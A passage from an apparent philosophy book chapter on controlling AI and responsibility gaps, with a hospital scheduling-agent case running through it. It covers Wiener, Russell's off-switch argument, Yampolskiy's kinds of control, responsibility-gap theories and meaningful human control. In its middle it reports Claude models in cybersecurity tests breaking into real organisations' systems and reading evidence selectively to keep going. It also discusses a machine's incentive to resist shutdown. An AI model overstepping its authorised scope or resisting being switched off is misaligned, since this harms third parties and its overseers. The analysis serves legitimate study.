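Wiener illustrates the gap between goal and wish with a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An off switch alone would do little for the owner, who also needs the information to know when to use it. Wiener compares people who lack such information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they no longer sense where their limbs are. If people cannot interfere with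 a machine once it has started, Wiener argues, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want.

He doubted that people could keep a machine subordinate. People want a slave to be both subservient and intelligent enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagines a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman and quietly running the household. A World Economic Forum essay (2018) describes much the same conflict between the stated aim of building smarter machines and the hope for better slaves. Unlike the Greek, a clever machine need not have wishes of its own. But to benefit from its intelligence, people have to let it choose the means, and the more it chooses, the less their orders determine what it does.

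The computer scientist Stuart Russell restated Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

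In 2017, Russell and three colleagues used a simple game to show why a machine might leave a decision to a person. The machine can take an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average over the possible values, and switching itself off is worth 0. The machine can also propose the action and wait. If the person allows the action when U is above zero and blocks it otherwise, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

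Suppose the hospital's agent gives a schedule change a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the manager blocks the change if it is bad. An agent built this way therefore has a reason to leave the manager's veto alone. It loses that reason if it is certain of U, because a check then adds nothing. If the manager is right with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 4, which beats acting only if p is above 0.6, and a manager who has to review sixty one-line reasons before six o'clock may not be that reliable.

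Russell's machine accepts correction because of the value it estimates that correction to have. This is a less secure basis for command than it first appears, but engineers can at least work on how the machine makes that estimate.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt the premise that machines might escape control. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or other inner states, while few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to look at how people embed AI in society now.

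This is a fair criticism of stories about rebellious robots, but it hardly applies to Wiener. His bottle factory, which has no inner life, has a badly chosen goal and an owner who finds out too late. The same is true of the hospital. Bareis and colleagues searched for their papers in September 2024, so the review could not cover what AI companies have since reported about their own systems.

### The car that stops on the motorway

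If command is the remedy for unsafe machines, a machine that obeyed every order ought to be very safe. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses the self-driving car that stops dead in traffic to show that it would not be. A passenger says "Please stop the car!", and he distinguishes four kinds of control by what the car does next:

- Under explicit control it stops at once, in the middle of the motorway.
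- Under implicit control it applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next service station.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order at all, and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

"Delegated" is a confusing label for the last of these, because a person who delegates usually keeps some authority, and here the passenger has none.

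Yampolskiy orders kinds of control from literal obedience to full delegation. At each step, the AI-driven car in his example relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own model of what is good for the passenger. He argues that literal obedience is unsafe and that full delegation gives up control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts his scheme and counts only failures of the two middle kinds, where developers have to trade safety against control, as loss of control. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can solve the control problem for a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he deliberately chose as the worst case. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

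The example is less damaging to the command framing than it looks, because "stop" can mean two things. The passenger may be making a request about the journey, which the car should interpret sensibly, or giving an emergency order after seeing a child in the road that the sensors have missed. In an emergency, a car that looks for a service station is dangerous. Trains have both a timetable and an emergency brake for these different needs. A defender of command can accept that most orders need interpretation and still insist that an emergency stop should have its own control and work literally. This answer fits Wiener's argument well, since he feared losing the power to interfere, though the passenger could still pull the brake at the wrong moment.

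### Whether "tool" still fits

A tool, in the usual sense, is passive. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, describes it as something that one person makes and another uses, and that stays where its user leaves it. He grants that AI systems have little in common with hammers, but thinks the metaphor remains practical because it makes people ask what a system is for and which uses to forbid. The phrase "a tool under command" is still a little odd, because taking an order requires interpreting it, which a tool like a hammer can't do.

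Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models complicates the description of AI as a tool under command. In each incident, models taking cybersecurity tests with a fictional target gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence selectively, in favour of continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly.

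All this can be read as the story of a faulty tool. People wrote the instructions, failed to say which systems were off limits, and left the internet connection open. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal anything, and it believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It has also improved the product. In simulations of the most serious case, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A manufacturer might write a similar report about a dangerous power saw, and Bryson could easily say who was responsible.

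Unlike a saw, an AI model can change its behaviour according to evidence about what it is acting on. One model stopped its attack after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. Another attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. To predict such behaviour, an operator has to consider what the model will infer and what it will treat as permitted, as they would with a subordinate but not with a tool. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave appropriately when other safeguards fail, which nobody expects of an ordinary saw.

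Describing the model as a tool is a good way to assign responsibility for the damage, because nothing in the incidents moves responsibility from the company to the model. But it is a poor guide to preventing another incident. People who think of the model as a tool will rightly check the connection, but may not think to test how the model behaves when it has mixed evidence about whether its situation is real. Anthropic said it had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the test's scope.

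### How developers word the relation

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and the wording has moved away from plain obedience. A "chain of command" was central to early versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users', to settle which instruction a model follows when they conflict. The ranking never required literal obedience, because OpenAI also asked models in those versions to consider what people meant.

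In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is now faithfulness to human intent. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. It should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which makes an instruction a form of evidence that can mislead. This corresponds to the car on Yampolskiy's list that looks for a service station. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

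Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, favors good values and judgment over strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, and rejects blind obedience even to Anthropic. Claude may refuse a task it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But it may not lie, sabotage work or evade monitoring to resist legitimate correction, and for now the constitution ranks this kind of safety above Claude's other ethical judgments. The constitution also leaves open whether Claude has moral standing, whereas Bryson wanted builders to make sure that AI systems had none.

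All of this wording describes an aim. Months after publishing its constitution, Anthropic disclosed the incidents, in which the models stuck to the exercise but missed what the people running it would have wanted. Either faithfulness to intent or good judgment would have prevented this if the training had fully worked.

The newer wording also changes who is in command. When a user gives an order to a machine that follows orders literally, the user decides what it will do. When a company trains a model to judge whether the order expresses what the user really wants, the company makes part of that decision, and on Bryson's principles it should be responsible for that part.

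## Whether responsibility requires control

Bryson's principles assume that when a machine does harm, some maker, owner or operator can take responsibility. Six years before her chapter, Andreas Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody can take responsibility. He relied on an idea of fairness that most people share, that people are not to blame for what they could not control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) gives the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel while moving. She is blameless if she drove responsibly and had the car checked regularly, because she had no control over what happened.

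### Machines that learn

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, saying that an operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do in normal use. For simple things, common knowledge takes the place of the manual. Someone who burns the house down with a non-defective candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

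No manual can do this for a machine that goes on learning after delivery. Matthias's argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do in the light of them.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it learns to do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does, although it seems that somebody should be.

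Most of Matthias's paper defends the claim that makers and users lack control. Programmers can inspect and correct every instruction they write, but they can only test a neural network and infer from the results what it has learned. A system that learns by trial and error while in use also has to make some of its errors in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's overall performance will approach the best possible, but that doesn't guarantee a short wait for any particular passenger. In another example, a robotic pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

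Adding a human checker does not always help. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A pathologist could check the program's results, but a clinic that had one would not need the program.

Matthias says little about why the machine cannot be responsible. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) gives the usual reason: current AI systems may act on their own to some degree, but they are not moral agents, and only moral agents can be morally responsible.

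Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to deal with the gap through new moral practices and laws. But in 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because the laws of war require that there is always somebody to hold justly responsible for a death.

"Responsibility" also has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four things that AI can undermine:

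- Culpability is deserving blame for a wrong. An automated car may crash in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who uses an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. It suffers when a government relies on a private company's software that outsiders cannot easily examine.
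- Active responsibility is the duty to pursue shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm. Engineers fall short of it if they look only at the technical benefits of what they build.

Matthias's argument is about culpability. The other three kinds of responsibility can fail even when it is clear who is to blame. If the hospital manager can give the patient's family no explanation beyond "theatre efficiency", moral accountability has failed, no matter who caused the delay.

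### Blame for earlier choices

The hospital case is not quite an example of Matthias's gap. Its scheduling agent got its preference for full theatres from the vendor's update, not from learning on the wards, and the vendor could have tested the update on old schedules first. A closer match would be an agent that gradually came to favour full theatres over several months of use, without an update and without anyone noticing.

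Even then, somebody may be to blame. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) holds that the harms such machines cause are either blameless or indirectly the fault of a designer, engineer, manufacturer or regulator. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) explains indirect blame with the case of a drunk driver who cannot control the car properly by the time he crashes, but could have arranged another way home while he was sober. With machines, the earlier choice and the later harm may involve different people, as when somebody sabotages a car that another person then drives. In the altered hospital case, the earlier choice might be the directors' decision to look only at monthly totals.

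Gong (2025) turns this thought into a rule that responsibility should fall primarily on people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that made the later situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. The directors meet the first condition, since they bought the agent and closed the old scheduling office, but they may not meet the second. Directors of a charity hospital may expect nothing for themselves, and a rural clinic may adopt Matthias's cancer program purely for its patients' sake. Gong holds that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one person who meets both conditions, but these cases make that doubtful.

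Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works only if that choice was wrong when somebody made it. Driving to a party with no plan for getting home sober is wrong, but buying a scheduling agent that makes fewer harmful mistakes than the old office may not be, even if the directors know that it will make some. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) is stricter about medicine, arguing that clinicians will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. Those who adopt an opaque system lose insight into the basis of a diagnosis, while those who refuse it remain stuck with human error and bias. But if every clinician is culpable, culpability does not help to tell careful clinicians from careless ones. It seems fairer to say that a clinician who weighed the two risks honestly is not culpable.

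Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, avoid the question of foresight by arguing from rights. In their view, nobody should grant freedom of action to a being that cannot recognise the same freedom in others and take the blame for violating their rights. A machine cannot do this, so its users lend it their own right to act. The hospital would then be responsible for the agent much as it is for its own acts, whether or not it could predict what the agent would do. This helps the patient, who knows whom to hold responsible. It is less fair to the hospital when a vendor can change the machine overnight, because the hospital never agreed to lend its right to the changed machine.

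Some of this trouble is older than AI. In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that no single contribution seems to deserve much blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to this problem unless AI systems are responsible moral agents. If they are, he argues, people should think of them as they do responsible collective agents, such as companies. On his account, AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and greatly increases the number of systems.

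This fits the hospital case well, because the manager, the directors and the vendor each did a little. It fits the robotic pet less well, because a hobbyist who built the pet alone would be the only person involved and might still have been unable to foresee the gallop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a more balanced account. They agree that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before AI, but add that opaque systems make it harder for any individual to foresee what will happen.

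### Whether it matters if nobody is to blame

Suppose the directors and the vendor did everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, and the patient still came to harm. Matthias would see a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the concept is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame somebody, but nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So either there is somebody to blame or blame is not fitting.

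The argument is valid, but it refutes a stronger claim than Matthias needs. People who lose a relative in a freak accident often feel that somebody ought to take responsibility, and they may still feel this way after an inquiry finds no fault. A gap in this weaker sense is coherent, since it is a mismatch between what people expect after a harm and what they can fairly demand.

The expectation may still be mistaken. Sparrow pointed out that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such comparisons the anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that is not a moral agent is more like a young child than an adult soldier. People do not blame a young child who shoots someone, but they do ask who gave the child the gun, which leads back to earlier choices.

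John Danaher goes further in a 2022 paper on tragic choices, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A hospital with ten free hours in its theatres and twenty hours of urgent operations will fail some patients whatever it does, and whoever draws up the list bears the burden of that choice. People sometimes cope by passing such choices to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Danaher argues that a machine could take over the choice with less burden on people, but only if they accept that nobody is then fully responsible for it.

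This is plausible when every option is about equally bad. The gallbladder operation was different, because the agent postponed it to fill the theatres and no urgent case required the delay. A hospital that welcomed responsibility gaps in general would also have trouble telling tragic choices from bad ones, since it would have less reason to look into either.

### Control gaps

If blame is the wrong thing to look for, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest looking at the machine's control over its own actions. A machine has a control gap when this control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call their version guidance control and make it a condition of responsibility. It requires that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons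 and is the agent's own. A scheduling program does not understand that a ruptured gallbladder matters more than an idle theatre, but its makers can try to make it behave as if it did.

How much control is enough depends on the risk to others. A drunk driver exposes people to an unacceptable risk, while a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not. The standard may be stricter for machines, because people forgive certain failings in each other as part of being human. So a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced can still have a control gap.

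The idea is useful because it applies before anybody comes to harm. The hospital's agent had a control gap from the night of the update, and would have had one even if every postponed patient had recovered. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to find and close such gaps. They list four ways of doing it:

- Turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, which is not a practical option for the hospital.
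- Give its operators meaningful control over it.
- Surround it with safety barriers, some of which prevent harmful events and some of which limit the damage.
- Restrict where and how people may use it.

Requiring a surgeon's signature for urgent postponements would be a preventive barrier. The hospital could also have a nurse phone every postponed patient and ask about new pain, to limit the harm when a wrong postponement still happens.

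Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also infer, too hastily, that if a machine has a control gap, the people behind it must have failed in their duty. Suppose the vendor had tested the update as thoroughly as anyone knew how, and the drift appeared only in combination with this hospital's records. If "acceptable risk" means a risk that looked acceptable on the evidence, the agent had no control gap, although it was dangerous. If it means the risk the agent actually posed, the agent had a control gap and nobody was at fault. On both readings, a machine can be dangerous without anyone being at fault, which is close to what worried Matthias. It is safer to ask whether the machine is controlled well enough, and to leave open whether anybody is to blame if it is not.

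Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, separates two problems that the old concept of a responsibility gap combined. An epistemic responsibility gap is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The hospital has both, and they need different remedies. A record of who approved the update, and on what tests, would help an investigator identify who is to blame, but it would do nothing about the misalignment, because the people able to step in would still lack the information they needed.

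### Control in ordinary human action

All these critics accept that blame depends on control at some point. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) consider control and knowledge a "red herring", because people lack full control and self-knowledge in ordinary action too. Psychologists have reported that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues affect people's decisions. When asked for their reasons, people often make up plausible ones without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well some of these findings hold up.

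A clinician may miss a diagnosis and be unable to say why, even with hindsight. She can report only that she saw the symptoms and laboratory results and misjudged them. People would still think the patient has someone to hold responsible.

Vallor and Vierkant explain this with a theory that being responsible is a skill, like mountain biking. People have to keep working at it, and they need other people's reactions to do so. The patient's pain and anger may lead the clinician to check her next doubtful case with a colleague, even if she never learns why she got this one wrong. Blame for a past act can therefore be justified because it helps people become more responsible, even when they could not have acted better at the time.

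An old disagreement underlies this, which Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, describe as a question of metaphysical priority. One side thinks that people should hold somebody responsible only if that person already is responsible, which depends on facts about their knowledge and control. The other side, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", starts from the practice of holding one another responsible and uses it to explain what being responsible is. A lack of control seems to rule out responsibility on the first view, while those who hold the second can ask whether a different practice would serve people better.

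Holding people responsible works only if people's reactions can affect somebody. A clinician's decisions can affect the patient's health, and the patient's response can affect the clinician's reputation, income and self-respect. Vallor and Vierkant then change the case so that the patient uploads test results, an AI system returns a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is left permanently disabled. The medical professional involved only checks samples of the system's results, as part of a team with engineers and data scientists. Nobody on the team has met the patient. It is unclear which of them should face the patient, or whether any of them would think it their duty. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap because the system can hurt the patient but includes nobody whom the patient trusted and whom the patient's response can affect.

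In Vallor and Vierkant's last variation, one medic invented, built and deployed the system alone. She has no more control than the team did and understands the error no better, yet the patient should clearly turn to her. They therefore conclude that the team lacked the right relation to the patient.

The comparison shows that somebody can be answerable without understanding the error, but it is less convincing about control. The inventor alone decided to release the system, and she alone can alter or withdraw it, which is the last of Nyholm's five aspects of control. No member of the team could do that without the others.

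Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. An airline's desk agent can neither rebook a stranded passenger nor call anyone who could, and can do little more than point to an app. She feels the passenger's anger, so she is vulnerable enough, but the anger achieves nothing because she has no power over the problem. Control does matter here, but it is the power to put the harm right, whereas Matthias asked who could have prevented it.

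### Owing an answer without being at fault

What the clinician owes her patient is an answer. Answerability means being open to a justified demand, from the people affected, to explain and make good what happened. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can owe an answer even for harm that they could not have prevented. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. On Kiener's account, it is enough for answerability that a person meets two conditions:

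- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both, however carefully he drove. He should acknowledge his part, explain what happened as he saw it, say what precautions he took, and assure the family that he takes the child's life seriously. He owes this answer, which may be short, even if the family already know he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him. Evidence that he took care clears him of blame under Kiener's strict answerability, whereas it would make no difference under strict legal liability.

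To support this, Kiener uses the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to act on it. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, but could not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver aimed to protect pedestrians and failed, so he too should do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would insult the family and add to the harm. Kiener proposes that strict answerability best explains why that would be wrong, but says the argument is not conclusive.

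The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. The driver does not endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds for driving differently in future. Much of this dispute is about which question the driver is expected to answer. Shoemaker is right that the driver has no decision to explain to the family, but the driver can tell them what happened and whether he cares, and it would be strange to think they had no right to ask.

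It is harder to say whether his duty comes from having caused the death. Vallor and Vierkant describe someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver scrape it. The borrower still owes the friend an explanation and help with the police report, because the friend trusted them with the car. So people can be answerable for something they neither caused nor could have stopped, but they owe only an explanation and as much help as they can give.

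Applied to AI, Kiener's conditions cover many people. He imagines that Carol designs an automated car's software to speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well. In fog, the software mistakes a brief gap for a clear road, the car accelerates, and the tyres slip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and so do any testers, interface designers and regulators who contributed. Some may have a stronger obligation than others, but even those who contributed little have one.

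Matthias finds nobody responsible, but Kiener finds too many people responsible. It is impractical to demand an answer from all of them, and singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody in a suitable position can volunteer to take responsibility. Doing so gives the others permission to hold that person answerable, which removes the injustice.

This may work between decent individuals. But companies whose lawyers advise them to admit nothing are unlikely to volunteer after an accident, so deciding beforehand who will answer for one would be more reliable. Kiener also thinks that a fair and workable system of answerability would make blame unnecessary, except where an inquiry finds real fault. Victims who want somebody to suffer will disagree, but it is unclear that they have a right to that when nobody did anything wrong.

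### The people who need an answer

Both Matthias and Kiener begin with the person who acted. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, would rather begin with the person affected. They break the traditional concept of responsibility into five elements and illustrate them with a stolen book. The thief is responsible for the theft, to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. Coeckelbergh and Loh think philosophers, who have mostly studied people in the thief's position, have underestimated the importance of those in the owner's, who are the reason anyone asks about responsibility.

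Coeckelbergh and Loh develop this by drawing on Emmanuel Levinas, a philosopher for whom ethics starts when another person faces me and asks something of me. That demand comes before any question about my freedom, intentions or control. They conclude that people should begin by responding themselves rather than looking for somebody to blame. They also suggest that people might be answerable to animals and things, with humans speaking on their behalf, though they grant that a particular rock may demand nothing of anybody.

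This way of thinking suggests that, before the gallbladder ruptured, the hospital could have put on each postponement notice the name and number of somebody who could restore the old date. The manager saw a list of changes and no patients, but the patient might have called that number to say the pain was getting worse. An arrangement for answering people can therefore improve control by supplying information, because the people affected often notice a problem first.

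The approach depends on an encounter, and this is its weakness. Coeckelbergh and Loh admit that it does not extend easily to collective and global settings, and they leave open whether a person's "face" can show itself through technology. The vendor's engineers may never hear of the patient. Levinas answers the question of who is responsible with "I am", which gives little guidance to an organisation where twenty people, or none, consider themselves responsible. Coeckelbergh and Loh present their proposal as an exploration that needs more work.

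### What the patient can demand

An investigator who thinks that responsibility requires control would look for fault in the hospital case. The vendor probably deserves the largest share of the blame, because it changed the model remotely without checking how the change affected real schedules. The directors deserve some for watching the agent so loosely and keeping no fallback. The manager deserves little, having had no way to know which change to veto, although people often blame whoever worked most closely with the machine.

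The investigation might take a year. If it found that nobody could have foreseen the drift, the patient would gain nothing from blame. Under the idea of a control gap, the vendor and the hospital would have to make the agent safer for later patients, whatever the investigator concluded about fault.

Answerability gives the patient a claim straight away. The patient can ask why the operation moved, who let it move, what the hospital will do about the three weeks in intensive care, and what it has changed since. The hospital has to answer these questions even if it did nothing wrong, because the patient trusted it with the operation. On Kiener's account, the vendor also owes an answer, because its update contributed to a kind of harm it had a duty to guard against.

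It matters whom the hospital sends. A medical director who can suspend the AI agent, arrange compensation and require the vendor to open its records could give the patient most of what an answer should contain. The manager also meets Kiener's conditions, because the manager had a duty to catch harmful changes and let this one through. But a manager who faced the family alone would, like the airline's desk agent, be exposed to their anger and unable to explain the AI agent's choice or change how it works. The manager might still want to apologise in person, and the family might want to hear it, but the hospital should not treat that apology as its own answer.

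## Meaningful human control

A medical director can suspend an AI agent and open a vendor's records only if someone arranged for that before anything went wrong. Meaningful human control is a name for such arrangements, which are supposed to keep people responsible for what an automated system does. Campaigners coined the phrase for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats adopted it before anyone had worked out what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the most influential philosophical account. Its aim was a standard that engineers could design for and that a highly autonomous machine could meet.

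In their view, putting a person in the chain of decisions is not enough. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has too little information to influence the process. Another operator may have the information and many controls, and still misjudge what the machine can do. The hospital manager, with sixty one-line reasons and a six o'clock deadline, has both problems.

### Guidance control

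Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the debate about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible only if their choices escape the ordinary influence of biology, upbringing and circumstance. Compatibilists think an agent can be responsible for an action that has causes, if the agent had the right sort of control over it. If responsibility required a special human power of choice, handing a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it. But compatibilists tie responsibility to the kind of process that leads to an action, and that process could include a machine.

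Guidance control is Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist account of the right sort of control, and they spell out its two conditions:

- The mechanism that leads to the action responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would get the person to recognise it and act differently.
- It is the agent's own if the agent has taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their decisions affect the world and that other people may react to them morally because of it.

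An agoraphobic may know he ought to help somebody in the street but be unable to make himself go out. He recognises a reason but fails to respond to it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well, but through a mechanism that is not their own because somebody else put it there. A person can own an unusual mechanism, though. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, and so is responsible for the result.

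Fischer and Ravizza were mostly thinking of what goes on inside one person when they set out their two conditions, responsiveness to reasons and ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a larger mechanism through which humans act, which includes a weapon, its interface and the people around it. They call the first requirement tracking and the second tracing. A system has to meet both to be under meaningful human control.

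### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which is meant to explain why a true and well-supported belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee when Federer is close to winning. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final between the same players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match in the old footage, and switches off, sure that he has won. Play resumes later and Federer does win. The belief is true and well supported, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

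Nozick therefore requires a belief to vary with the truth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the test to a military system M that reports whether children are present at a target. Call the claim that they are present P. Then M tracks P if two things hold:

1. If P were false, M would not report P.
2. If P were true, M would report P.

Both are claims about circumstances that may never have arisen, so a good record does not establish them. For example, a classifier trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies sorted new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to give the right answer against many backgrounds, including ones that nobody had thought to photograph. A probabilistic system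 can pass such a test, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's naval example has the same structure. They say that during the Falklands War of 1982, the Royal Navy's Goalkeeper system classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly. Exocets were French and France was an ally, but Argentina had fired this one. (The Royal Navy fitted Goalkeeper to its ships only after that war, so at least one detail of the story must be wrong.) The system could recognise a type of missile that allies normally used, but could not determine whether a particular missile was friendly. It therefore could not serve its commanders' purpose either, which was to shoot down enemy missiles, whoever had built them.

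Tracking requires the system to respond both to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change too. Designers can help by simplifying what the system has to deal with. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons if it has a lane to itself.

### Tracing

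The idea of ownership is harder to apply to machines, because a large system has many designers and users. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, and tracing extends this reasoning to such systems.

Van den Hoven had already discussed pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she skips the check and then cannot override the system, her responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But she also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to them if they made the check impossible or did their own work badly.

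Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the tracing condition from such cases. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for the moral decisions. Programmers may know the limits well but assume that commanders will make those decisions. Commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone involved means well.

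Rules alone do not fix this, because requiring generals to know something does not make them able to know it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, how much supervision the mission needs, whether anybody could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could hijack it, and how well its operators are trained.

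Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing helps prevent bad outcomes as well as assign blame, because it ensures that somebody is able and motivated to stop them. But their definition requires only understanding. A junior engineer might understand a system perfectly, know that everyone will blame her for its failures, and have no authority to change it. The definition would be better if it also required that authority.

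### Applying both conditions to the hospital

The hospital's scheduling agent failed the tracking condition from the night of the vendor's update. The directors still put clinical urgency first, but the agent's behaviour shifted towards keeping operating theatres full. It was not tracking the vendor's reasons either, since the vendor had not wanted the change. If a hospital accountant had privately hoped for fuller theatres, the agent would not have been tracking the accountant's reasons, because it would have kept filling theatres even if the accountant had changed their mind.

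The agent may have read in the records that the patient had a diseased gallbladder and still given this too little weight. A test that only compared its data with the records would have missed that fault. A better test would take old schedules, make one patient's condition more urgent, and check whether the agent scheduled that patient earlier.

Tracing fails here for the same reason it fails with the programmers and commanders. The vendor's engineers understand the model but assume the hospital checks the schedule. The manager knows that patients' families will complain to her but cannot tell how the model weighs urgency. The directors accept that they run the hospital but have never asked how the model works. The technician whom a follower of Simondon would employ could meet the tracing condition if the hospital also told the technician that they were responsible for the agent's mistakes.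 The hospital should also let the technician suspend updates, for the reason just given.

### Whose reasons, and whether they must be good

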